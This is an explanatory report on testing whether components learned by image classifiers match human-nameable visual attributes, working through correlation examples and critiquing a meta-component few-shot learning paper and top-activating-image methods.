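# Testing whether components learned by a neural network match visual attributes that people can name

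## Components, attributes and what it means for them to match

A neural network trained to classify photographs computes thousands of internal values. Nobody designs what these values represent; it is determined by training, which adjusts the network's weights until its answers are right often enough. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, try to name what the values represent. They may report that one part of a network detects stripes, or that another detects the colour red. Their evidence is usually a display of the images that give the part its highest values, and a correlation between those values and a separate measure of stripes or redness.

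How well such evidence supports a component's name depends on what the name is taken to mean. Calling a component a "stripe detector" might mean only that its values are high on images with stripes. It might mean that the stripes themselves cause the high values, or that the network uses those values to classify an animal as a zebra.

### From an image to one number

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the classic design for vision, the first layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights, adds up the products, and typically passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each filter produces a map with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer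 applies its own filters to these maps, and later layers repeat the process. Pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Near the end, the network has reduced the image $x$ to a single list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$, often several hundred entries long. A final layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum of those entries.

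A component is any part of this machinery that gives one number per image, called its activation. This definition is deliberately broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) similarly includes any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number, and excludes larger structures that return many numbers at once.

The simplest component is a unit, meaning one neuron or one filter. A filter produces a map of activations, so researchers take the map's maximum or average to get one number. In *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques*, Maji shows the image patches that most strongly activate several units of a network tuned on bird photographs. One unit's patches show yellow-red stripes, and another's show a particular beak shape.

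A component can also be a direction, which combines the units in a whole layer. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one for each entry of the feature vector $\phi(x)$, and its activation is the weighted sum $v \cdot \phi(x)$. A researcher might choose $v$ so that this sum separates photographs of striped cloth from photographs of plain cloth, which can work even if no single unit is strongly related to stripes.

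A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained on another network's activations. It represents them as a combination of a few latents from a large learned set. A layer of 640 numbers might get 10,000 latents, with only a few dozen above zero for any one image. If one latent were above zero for images of zebras, deckchairs and barcodes, and zero for nearly everything else, it would be a candidate for the name "stripes".

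Meta-components come from meta-learning, which trains a model across many small classification tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Zeng (2025), in *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, builds the classifier for a new class $c$ as a weighted sum of learned vectors, $w_c = \sum_n z_n^c e_n$. The score of image $x$ for that class is then

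$$w_c \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_n z_n^c \,(e_n \cdot \phi(x)),$$

so each meta-component $e_n$ contributes a number of its own, $e_n \cdot \phi(x)$, which the class weight $z_n^c$ scales up or down. Zeng describes one of these vectors as corresponding to a "stripe-shaped structure", going by the images most similar to it.

### Visual attributes and the people who define them

*Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) defines attributes as properties that people can observe in images and have named, such as "striped" or "four-legged". *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) adds that different objects share attributes, as zebras and tigers share stripes. A description built from shared attributes can therefore apply to a category for which nobody has collected photographs.

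Every attribute vocabulary results from people's choices. Maji's survey describes vocabularies from texture researchers, who settled on terms such as coarseness and directionality, from programs that mine captions on the web, and from studies that ask annotators to name the main ways in which a set of images varies. The choice of words limits what a test can find. In Maji's example, a red-beaked bird can count as having the part "red beak", or the part "beak" with the attribute "red". If a component responds only to red beaks, a list that contains "red" and "beak" separately has no correct name for it.

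Yes/no labels also work poorly for some attributes. An animal either has a head or does not, but Parikh and Grauman point out that people answer inconsistently when asked whether a half-smiling man is smiling, though they readily agree on which of two people smiles more.

According to Maji, the parts a network learns from class labels alone tend to capture whatever patterns are visually salient, and nothing guarantees that they will match parts people can name. Researchers therefore have to test whether a component matches an attribute.

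### Labels per category and labels per image

Testing a match requires knowing which images have the attribute. Two datasets that recur in this work provide this information in very different ways.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) introduced Animals with Attributes, a collection of over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Its labels come from an older table in which psychologists recorded how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each animal. Because copyright prevented free distribution of the photographs, Xian and colleagues later replaced them but kept the categories and attributes. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the new version, AwA2, reports that it has 37,322 images and credits the table to papers from 1991 and 2006. Since the labels describe kinds of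 animal, every zebra photograph gets the same ones, even if the zebra is a distant silhouette. Some attributes, such as the food habits that Maji lists, may not be visible in a photograph at all. Labelling by category saves work, because the table has only 4,250 entries, while labelling every image separately would require about 3.2 million judgements.

For the CUB-200-2011 dataset, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). They took 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups from an online tool for identifying birds. Belly colour alone has 15 options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image separately. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more subjective and prone to error than species names. Koh and colleagues noted in *Concept Bottleneck Models*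 (2020) that each label came from a single worker without birding expertise, and that one worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous.

To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues turned the per-image labels back into per-species ones by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112 of the 312. Much of the later work uses this processed version, so "labels from CUB" can mean either the per-image or the per-species labels.

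When labels are assigned per category, every image in a category has the same attribute labels. AwA2 has 37,322 images but only 50 distinct rows of labels. A component that recognises zebras by their outline will correlate with "striped", as will one that responds to stripes, and the labels on zebra photographs can't be used to distinguish the two. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that, with per-species labels, a model can get every attribute right by identifying the species and looking up its attributes, without any evidence from the image about the attributes themselves.

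CUB's per-species labels agree with workers' judgements of individual images on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, or about 84% when counting only the judgements workers were most certain about. They disagree partly because some body parts are out of view, partly because the majority vote for each species erases differences between sexes and plumages, and partly because workers made mistakes. The per-image labels are noisier, but they vary within a species, and a test needs that variation to separate an attribute from the species that usually has it.

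### Attribute classifiers

Most image collections have no attribute labels of either kind. Researchers then train an attribute classifier, a model that learns from labelled images to predict whether an attribute is present, and they apply it to the unlabelled ones. The plainest version is logistic regression on the feature vector:

$$p(\text{striped} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}.$$

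Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the output is close to 1 for images labelled striped and close to 0 for the rest. Xian and colleagues trained classifiers of this type, and Lampert and colleagues observed that one can train attribute classifiers in advance, on images unrelated to the task. Oikarinen and colleagues' list of the usual sources of attribute values includes labels made by a model, dataset labels, human raters, and synthetic images whose prompts serve as labels.

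The weights $w$ form a direction in feature space, so a classifier like this one is formally also a component, with a name that comes from its training labels. Correlating another component with it compares two learned functions. High agreement could mean that both respond to stripes or to something that usually accompanies stripes. For example, a classifier trained on per-category labels can learn to detect zebras instead of stripes.

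### Pearson's correlation on six images

The images on which researchers compare a component with an attribute make up the probing dataset. For each of its $n$ images they record the activation $a_i$ and the attribute value $c_i$, which is 1 or 0 for a yes/no label and something in between for a classifier's output. Pearson's correlation coefficient, one of 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues compare for this purpose, is

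$$r = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation. An image adds to the sum when its activation and its attribute value lie on the same side of their averages, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. The result runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying all activations by a positive constant does not change it.

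Take six invented images and a component that someone has called a stripe detector.

| Image | Activation | Activation minus mean | Striped? | Attribute minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tiger | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Striped jersey | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brown horse | 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| White mug | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

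The mean activation is 4 and the mean attribute value is 0.5. The squared differences between the activations and their mean add up to 24, so their average is 4 and $\sigma_a = 2$. The attribute values all lie 0.5 from their mean, so $\sigma_c = 0.5$. The products of the activation and attribute differences add up to 5, so $r = (5/6)/(2 \times 0.5) \approx 0.83$.

For a yes/no attribute the formula reduces to something more intuitive:

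$$r = \frac{(\text{mean activation with the attribute} - \text{mean without it})\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a},$$

with $p$ the share of images that have the attribute. Here the means are 5.67 and 2.33, and the result is again 0.83. If only one image in ten were striped, the same gap between the means and the same spread of activations would give 0.5. The coefficient thus belongs to a component, an attribute and a probing dataset together, and a different collection of images can change it while the network stays exactly as it was.

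More importantly, the three striped images in the table are also the only three in which strongly contrasting colours sit side by side. A column headed "high contrast" would therefore contain the same ones and zeros, and would have the same correlation of 0.83 with the component. Contrast is a confounder because it occurs together with stripes and could explain the correlation instead. Telling the two apart requires images that have only one of them, such as a harlequin jacket with no stripes or a cloth with stripes in two similar greys.

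### Association, encoding and use

In the weakest sense, a component matches an attribute if its activation and the attribute rise and fall together over a set of images. Correlations measure this association directly, and the top-activating images give a rougher view of it.

Encoding is a stronger claim than association. A component encodes an attribute if changing only that attribute in an image changes the component's activation. Suppose that most striped things in a probing dataset are zebras, and that the "stripe" component responds to an upright mane on a horse-like outline. Its activation will correlate strongly with "striped". But the component does not encode stripes, because its activation stays the same when a zebra photograph is edited to make the coat plain brown, or when stripes are added to a sofa.

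Saralajew and colleagues found this pattern in models that learn bird attributes from per-species labels. Some of their models computed each attribute score from a small patch of the image, so the researchers could see which part of the image the score depended on. For wing, body and tail attributes, the patch was often on the head. In a different type of model, the scores barely changed when the researchers covered the body part an attribute described.

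A network uses a component if removing or altering that component changes the network's output as predicted. Suppose a stripe component's activation does drop when someone paints out a zebra's stripes. Setting the component to zero may still leave the zebra score unchanged, because the final layer gives it almost no weight or because other components carry the same information. In that case the component encodes stripes, but the network doesn't rely on it. If the network did rely on it, removing it should lower the "zebra" score, perhaps raise "horse", and leave "teapot" unchanged. The prediction has to be that specific because damaging almost any busy part of a network will lower some score.

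Each of these claims is stronger than the last, but a stronger claim does not strictly imply a weaker one. A polysemantic component, one that responds to several unrelated things, might encode stripes but respond even more strongly to printed text, so its correlation with stripes could be close to zero on a dataset full of shop signs. Evidence that the network uses a component also does not show that the component's name is correct. Removing the mane-and-outline component might lower the zebra score just as removing a stripe component would, although stripes never affected it. Claiming that a network relies on stripes through a particular component therefore requires evidence of both encoding and use.

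## A worked case: meta-learned components and coloured shapes

Zeng's paper on meta-components presents top-activating images and correlations with attribute classifiers, the two usual kinds of evidence. The second test uses simple coloured shapes, so a short calculation can check the reasoning. Zeng posted the paper in November 2025 but notes in a footnote that the work dates from five years earlier and that many researchers have since arrived at similar ideas. The competing methods are therefore from about 2020.

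### Learning a class from a few photographs

Few-shot learning means learning a new class from a handful of examples. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, tested it by giving a model $k$ labelled images from each of $N$ classes that were absent from its training, then having it sort further images into those classes. Guessing is right one time in $N$, or 20% of the time with five classes.

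Vinyals and colleagues argued that training should resemble the test, so they trained their network in episodes, the small tasks used in meta-learning. For each episode, the training program picks a few classes, such as cats and dogs, and draws a few labelled images of each as the support set. It then draws more images of the same classes as the query set. The network uses the support set to classify the query images, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The next episode has different classes, so over thousands of episodes training favours features that are useful for many tasks.

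Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, reduced the classifier to an average. They took the mean of the feature vectors of a class's support images, called it the class's prototype $p_c$, and assigned each query image to the class with the nearest prototype. With squared distance, this is a linear classifier:

$$-\lVert \phi(x) - p_c \rVert^2 = -\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2 + 2\,p_c \cdot \phi(x) - \lVert p_c \rVert^2.$$

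The first term is the same for every class, so the choice between classes depends only on a weighted sum of the features, with weights $2p_c$, plus an offset. In five-way tasks on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs from 100 classes, the method classified 49.4% of images correctly with one example per class and 68.2% with five. Prototypes are still in use. *Feature Decomposition-Recomposition in Large Vision-Language Model for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* describes freezing a large pre-trained model such as CLIP and combining its features into prototypes as an intuitive way to add new classes without losing the old ones.

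Features trained on one set of classes can work badly on another. Vinyals and colleagues tested the features of Inception, a standard image classifier, on five-way tasks with one example per class. Accuracy was 87.6% when the unseen classes were a random sample of ImageNet, and 59.8% when they were all dogs and the training data contained no dogs. Dog breeds are harder to tell apart in any case, but the network's training had also done little to require telling them apart.

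Zeng's own example is fruit. A model trained to name fruits learns to place red and green apples close together and red apples far from red strawberries. Both placements are wrong if the next task is to sort fruit by colour. Zeng proposes learning components for "subclass-level structures", such as "apple", "red" and "green", and letting each task weight them differently.

### How the components make a classifier

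Zeng first trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, to get a good encoder $\phi$, and then runs 20,000 episodes with 15 query images per class. In each episode, the method averages the support images of class $c$ into a class summary $p_c$, exactly as in prototypical networks. It then compares the summary with every component $e_n$ by the cosine of the angle between them. These scores are the class weights in the sum $w_c = \sum_n z_n^c e_n$:

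$$z_n^c = \cos(p_c, e_n) = \frac{p_c \cdot e_n}{\lVert p_c \rVert\,\lVert e_n \rVert}.$$

The resulting classifier has no offset. When the network misclassifies a query image, training changes both the encoder and the components. The method never uses attribute labels. A second version also adjusts the scores $z_n^c$ by a few steps of gradient descent on the support set, with the encoder and the components held fixed.

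To see how the sum works, suppose the feature vector has two entries, the components are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the class summary is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and $w_c = (0.6, 0.8)$. Now replace the components with $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which are the same pair rotated. The scores become 1 and 0, and $w_c$ is again $(0.6, 0.8)$. In both cases the classifier is the class summary divided by its length. The same happens whenever the components are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and equally long, and there are as many of them as entries in the feature vector, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one such set over another.

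Zeng does push the components towards orthogonality. The worry is that, without some constraint, many components would settle on the most common structures and none on the rare ones, which a new task might need. The training objective therefore includes a penalty, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$R = \sum_{i \neq j} (e_i \cdot e_j)^2.$$

This is zero when every pair of components is orthogonal. Zeng adapted it from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the paper on the image generator BigGAN, which dropped the terms with $i = j$ to avoid constraining the vectors' lengths. Zeng's printed formula has two conflicting forms, one with the inner products squared and one without. Only the squared form reaches its minimum when the components are orthogonal. That form differs from BigGAN's penalty by at most a constant, which has no effect on training, yet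 Zeng reports that the new penalty worked better.

The method does well on the benchmarks of its time. On tieredImageNet, which has 608 classes in 34 broad categories and keeps training and test categories apart, the version with adjusted scores reached 71.0% accuracy with one example per class and 85.7% with five. The best competitor in Zeng's comparison reached 70.8% and 84.8%. The margins of error are above 0.2 points, so only the five-example lead is clear. Differences in training may account for some of that lead, because Zeng took the competitors' figures from their original papers. Removing the orthogonality penalty lowered accuracy by 0.88 points with one example and 0.66 with five. In a separate comparison without score adjustment, accuracy rose from 69.2% with 160 components to 70.8% with 640, the number of entries in the feature vector, and was slightly lower with 960 or 1,280.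 These results are evidence that the combined classifier works, but they don't show what any single component responds to.

Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2018), in *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition*, named the components in advance. They gave the network attribute labels during training and learned one vector per attribute, training image features to lie close to the vectors of the attributes present. They too added an orthogonality penalty, because some attributes nearly always occur together: most natural scenes in their data also contain vegetation. With one example per class, their full method raised the share of images whose correct class was among the top five guesses by 6.4 points on CUB's birds and by 8 points on a set of scenes. However, the labels describe categories, so the problem of zebras and stripes remains. Zeng needs no labels but has to find out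 afterwards what the components mean.

### Four components and their images

For the first test, Zeng took four of the components trained on tieredImageNet and displayed the images most similar to each, using the same cosine score that builds the classifiers. According to Zeng, one component corresponds to a dog's head, another to a stripe-shaped structure, another to an oval and the last to crowded straight lines. Zeng presents these results as evidence that the components capture diverse latent substructures.

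Zeng does not say how the four components were chosen. If they came from the model with 640 components, they are fewer than 1% of the total, and the other 636 might look just as orderly or have no common theme. Tokmakov and colleagues had already called this way of interpreting network activations highly subjective.

The dog component may represent dogs as a whole rather than their heads. Most photographs of dogs show the head, so a vector pointing towards the average dog photograph would rank much the same images at the top. One component of the rotated pair in the example above was of this kind and coincided with the class summary. This matters because Zeng wants to show that components capture structures below the level of the class, such as a head. Zeng also does not say whether the displayed images came from the training classes or from unseen ones. If training included dogs, a component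 for dogs as a whole would be unsurprising.

### Eleven components and eleven attribute classifiers

The second test replaces photographs with geometric figures in five shapes (circle, triangle, quadrilateral, pentagon and hexagon) and six colours (black, blue, green, orange, red and yellow). Zeng meta-trained 11 components and, separately, used ordinary supervised learning to train 11 attribute classifiers, one for each shape and one for each colour. Zeng then compared every component with every classifier, producing a grid of 121 Pearson coefficients.

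Zeng calls the correlation strong, even though the two sets were trained separately, and concludes that the components "can be regarded as linear combinations of the attribute learners". Zeng then reasons that because people can perceive shapes and colours, the components have learned the substructures the paper set out to capture.

An advantage of the design is that every attribute is visible in every image. A set in which each shape appears in each colour would also remove the link between attribute and category that complicates tests on natural photographs. But the paper omits much of the information needed to judge the result. Zeng shows the coefficients only in a figure, without giving any values in the text or explaining what counts as strong. There is no chance baseline, such as the same grid for random or untrained vectors. Zeng also doesn't report the number of images or whether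 all the combinations were equally common.

The paper also does not describe the classes in the toy episodes. If the network had to sort figures by colour in some episodes and by shape in others, the training labels already contained the attributes, and it is not surprising that the components follow them. If the classes were combinations such as "red triangle", finding separate components for red and for triangle would be more impressive. The choice of 11 components also matches the number of attributes exactly, so knowledge of the attributes entered the experiment at least through that choice.

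Finally, Zeng does not say what the Pearson coefficient was computed over. A component and a linear attribute classifier are both lists of weights, so the coefficient could be the correlation between the two lists, entry by entry. It could also be the correlation between their responses to the same images. These two calculations can give opposite results.

### Correlating weights and correlating responses

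Correlating weights is an established technique. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) used it to test whether a network that recognises parts of a fetus in ultrasound images relies on traces left by the scanner. The researchers froze the network's encoder and trained a new final layer to identify the scanner, which it did with 77% accuracy, so the features did contain information about the scanner. But the weight vectors for the scanners were nearly orthogonal to those for the body parts, which the researchers took as a sign that the network did not use this information.

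They then tested the method on a case where they expected a shortcut. They removed images until most of those for each body part came from a single scanner (700 of the 1,000 femur images, for example) and trained again. The cosines between body-part and scanner weights, which stayed low with balanced data, rose, most of all in a network trained on both tasks at once. So similar weights can reveal that two classifiers share features.

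*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* took two precautions that Zeng does not mention. Before comparing weights, the researchers projected them onto the main directions of variation in their image features, keeping enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. They also measured the similarity between the weights of unrelated classifiers and found that the values were narrowly distributed around zero. That baseline has a weakness, because its classifiers came from networks trained separately. The tenth entry of one network's feature vector need not mean the same as the tenth entry of another's, so cosines between their weights could be near zero even for related tasks. Zeng's experiment may have the same problem. If "separately" means that the attribute classifiers had their own encoder, comparing their weights with the components' weights would make little sense, and only the responses would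 be comparable.

Now suppose that everything shares one encoder. The response of component $e_i$ to an image is $e_i \cdot \phi(x)$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each entry of $\phi(x)$ varies over the images and how closely each pair of entries varies together. Then the covariance between the responses of two components is $e_i^\top \Sigma\, e_j$, and their correlation is

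$$r_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top \Sigma\, e_j}{\sqrt{(e_i^\top \Sigma\, e_i)(e_j^\top \Sigma\, e_j)}}.$$

The same formula applies when $e_j$ is the weight vector of an attribute classifier, as long as we use the classifier's weighted sum rather than the probability computed from it.

If two features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the components $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have orthogonal weights, with a cosine of 0. But their responses have a correlation of 0.8, because each response is the value of one feature. Conversely, the responses of $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 1)$ are uncorrelated, because their covariance is $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$, but their weights have a cosine of −0.62.

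Orthogonal weights thus guarantee unrelated responses only under special conditions. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) introduced a penalty like Zeng's to make feature detectors less correlated, but *Neural Random Projection* (2020) states that this requires the inputs to the layer to be uncorrelated. Trained networks can even give correlated features orthogonal directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks had to store four features in two dimensions, and the features came in pairs that were always present or absent together. The networks tended to put the two members of a pair in orthogonal directions. Zeng's penalty therefore keeps the components' weights apart, but it doesn't ensure that different components respond to different images.

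The attribute classifiers add a further complication, because their weights show how to read an attribute from the features, not how the attribute changes the features. Suppose that one feature measures redness plus brightness and another measures brightness alone. The best classifier for red subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -1)$, but making an image redder moves its features in the direction $(1, 0)$. The component $(0, 1)$ measures only brightness, so its response is unrelated to redness if the two vary independently. Yet its weights have a cosine of −0.71 with those of the red classifier, so comparing the weights would wrongly suggest a strong negative link to red.

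*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrated this divergence on simulated data in which the concept shifted points along one axis and noise spread them along another direction. Classifier weights tilted away from the concept's axis to cancel the noise, while a method that estimated the shift itself recovered the axis. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a classifier may give weight to a source with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. The study corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the recordings, and the result shows which sources vary with the decoded variable.

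The grid shows at most that components and attributes are associated over the toy images, and it may not show this if Zeng correlated weights rather than responses.

### Are the components linear combinations of the attributes?

The more ambitious part of Zeng's conclusion is that each component is a linear combination of the attribute classifiers. A grid of pairwise correlations cannot establish this. If a component is a linear combination of "red" and "triangle", its response to a red triangle must be the sum of what it gives for redness and what it gives for triangularity. A component that responds only to red triangles behaves differently:

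| Figure | Red plus triangle | Red triangles only |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |

Both would correlate with "red" and with "triangle". To tell them apart, one has to find the weighted sum of all 11 attribute outputs that best fits the component's responses, then calculate the share of the variance in the responses that this sum reproduces. This share, $R^2$, is 1 for an exact linear combination. Zeng reports no such fit, but one can work out what $R^2$ would be for components with no tendency towards shapes or colours. The calculation below is new to this report.

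Assume that the toy set contains equally many images of each of the $5 \times 6 = 30$ combinations of shape and colour, and that a component responds identically to every image of a combination, whatever the figure's size or position. Assume also that each attribute classifier is perfect, with an output of 1 when its attribute is present and 0 otherwise. A component's behaviour on the dataset is then a list of 30 numbers, one for each combination. Correlation ignores the average of these numbers, and subtracting it leaves 29 dimensions in which the list can vary.

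The 11 attribute classifiers cover only some of these. Every figure has exactly one shape, so the five shape outputs always add up to 1, and any four of them determine the fifth. Shapes therefore account for four dimensions and, by the same argument, colours account for five. These nine dimensions contain every pattern of the form "an amount for the shape plus an amount for the colour". The other $4 \times 5 = 20$ dimensions contain the interactions, where the effect of a colour depends on the shape.

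Now draw the component's 30 responses at random, independently and from the same bell curve. The resulting pattern has no preference for any of the 29 dimensions, so on average the nine that belong to the attributes receive their proportional share:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{9}{29} \approx 0.31.$$

A weighted sum of shapes and colours would therefore explain nearly a third of the variance in a meaningless response, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the response and the best-fitting sum. Individual draws vary, and about one in twenty would give an $R^2$ above 0.52.

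The component that responds only to red triangles also has an $R^2$ of 9/29. Its correlation is 0.42 with "red", 0.37 with "triangle", and about −0.09 with each of the other shapes and colours. It doesn't respond to a red circle or a blue triangle, but in a coloured grid of these correlations, two cells would stand out against nine pale ones, and a reader could easily conclude that the component adds red and triangle. The component that does add them would have correlations of 0.68 with "red" and 0.73 with "triangle".

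The attributes span only nine dimensions, which also limits what Zeng's claim could mean for the whole set of components. If all 11 were exact linear combinations of the attributes, at least two would be redundant on this dataset given the other nine. The orthogonality penalty is meant to prevent such redundancy.

The figure of 0.31 depends on the assumptions. If the classifiers are imperfect, so that the output for "red" differs a little between circles and triangles, their outputs could span up to 11 dimensions, which would raise the expected value to 11/29, or 0.38. Responses that vary with a figure's size or position would lower it, because the attributes cannot explain that variation. If Zeng correlated weights, the expected value depends instead on the length of the feature vector, which the paper does not give for the toy experiment. With 640 entries, as on tieredImageNet, 11 classifiers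 would account for less than 2% of a random vector on average. With 11 entries, 11 independent classifiers could reproduce any vector exactly.

Real components also differ from random lists of 30 numbers because they are all computed from the same features. If the encoder represented each figure as the sum of a shape part and a colour part, every direction in feature space would have an $R^2$ of 1, including directions picked at random after training. A high $R^2$ would then be a result of the encoder, not of anything particular to the meta-components. To attribute the fit to the components, Zeng would have to show that they fit the attributes better than random directions in the same encoder's feature space do.

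## Looking at the images that activate a component most

Zeng named four components by displaying the images most similar to each one and looking for what they had in common. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes such displays as one of the two most widely used methods for interpreting single components. The other is feature visualisation, in which a program creates a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the component's activation.

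### From a ranking to a name

To find a component's top-activating images, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the component's activation for each one and sorts the images from highest activation to lowest. The first $k$ images, often five or nine, go into a grid, and a person names whatever they share. The researcher can also add heatmaps that show where a filter responded by stretching the filter's activation map over each image.

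He, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021) used this method to interpret *CORL*, a few-shot classifier. CORL has a dictionary of 512 vectors, which training pulls towards feature vectors that recur at individual positions in the training images. A dictionary vector's activation at a position is its cosine similarity to the image's feature vector there. He and colleagues displayed the image regions that activated a few of the dictionary vectors. Some responded to tyres, others to animal heads or parts of bottles, although the training data had no labels for parts. The paper does not report how many of the 512 respond to recognisable parts, and it includes no test with human raters. He and colleagues also tried a dictionary of 1,024 vectors, which lowered accuracy slightly, and suggested that many vectors in such a large dictionary might respond to meaningless background.

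The name given to a component depends partly on the dataset, because the grid can show only images from that dataset. A component that responds to any closely spaced parallel lines would show zebras in a collection of animal photographs, but blinds and radiators in a collection of rooms. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described a similar problem in the language model BERT. They ran a large set of sentences through the model, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated the neuron most. These sentences could seem to share a consistent pattern and still be misleading about what the neuron responds to. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the data, since common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They recommend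 repeating such experiments on several datasets.

The choice of $k$ is especially important for polysemantic components. Suppose that a component responds to both stripes and printed text, and that one in five of its strongly activating images shows text. If the two kinds of image come in random order, the probability that the top $k$ all show stripes is $0.8^k$. The component would therefore look like a pure stripe detector in 33% of cases with a grid of five images, 13% with nine and 0.4% with 25. If text activates the component slightly less than stripes do, the first text image might come after a thousand striped ones, and no grid of practical size would include it.

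Researchers also choose which components to display. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for language models, reports interpretability scores averaged over 100 latents per method, drawn at random from those that passed two filters, one on activation and one on the number of text passages. The average therefore excludes latents that failed either filter, which could be much harder to interpret.

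### Five images per component in Salient ImageNet

In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers to judge each component from five images. The aim was to find attributes that help a network recognise a class without being part of the object, such as fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. The components were the 2,048 units just before the final layer of a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to pixels. Earlier work had suggested that units in such networks often correspond to attributes people can recognise.

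For each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, Singla and Feizi selected the five units that contributed most to the class score. A unit's contribution was its average activation over images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied by its weight in the class score. Workers saw the five images from the class that activated the unit most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images that a program had altered to raise the activation further. The workers decided whether the visual attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They had to give reasons, but the study didn't collect or compare names for the attributes. For 1,000 of the 1,160 combinations of unit and class, a majority of five workers decided that the attribute belonged to the main object.

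The heatmaps and altered images helped because photographs alone often suggest a name that is too general. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, a person might have named the unit "landscape", but the heatmap showed that it responded to the ground and not to the water or sky. In another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image, which made the wires more prominent, indicated that the unit responded to the wires.

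Singla and Feizi then checked whether the attribute in the top five images also appeared further down the ranking. For each unit and class, they took the 65 images with the highest activation, about 5% of the images in the class. They showed workers the first five and the last five of these, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute in both groups. The majority answered "same" for 152 (95%) of the 160 unit-class pairs that workers had earlier judged not to concern the object.

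This is good evidence that the displays were not flukes of the first five images. But the check left out all 1,000 combinations that concerned the object, as well as the other 95% of images in each class. Each comparison also used images from only one class. If a unit responds to water in photographs of ducks and to glass in photographs of buildings, workers who see only the duck photographs will consistently and confidently conclude that it responds to water.

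Singla and Feizi also added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how often a different, ordinarily trained network still recognised the class. For "drake", where its accuracy was 95.4%, noise in any of the regions outside the bird, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points. Noise in regions on the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This suggests that the second network relied heavily on the surroundings. It doesn't establish exactly what the unit in the first network encodes, because a unit that highlights water could be responding to its colour, ripples or reflections.

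### Recognising bird parts without naming them

In *Learning Compositional Representations for Effective Low-Shot Generalization*, Mishra, Zhu and Saligrama (2022) used crowd workers to test learned components without asking them to name the components. Their model, Recognition as Part Composition (RPC), finds a few parts in each image and describes each part as a mixture of learned prototypes. A prototype's activation is its share of the mixture. For the human tests, they trained a model on eight bird species from CUB, with three parts and five prototypes per part, and held out two more species. Five workers answered each question.

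In the first task, workers saw the three parts the model had cropped from a photograph and picked the species from four options or "none of the above". The majority answer was correct for 94.2% of 502 examples. The crops therefore contain enough information to identify these birds, including the two species absent from training. The result doesn't show whether any one prototype has a coherent meaning.

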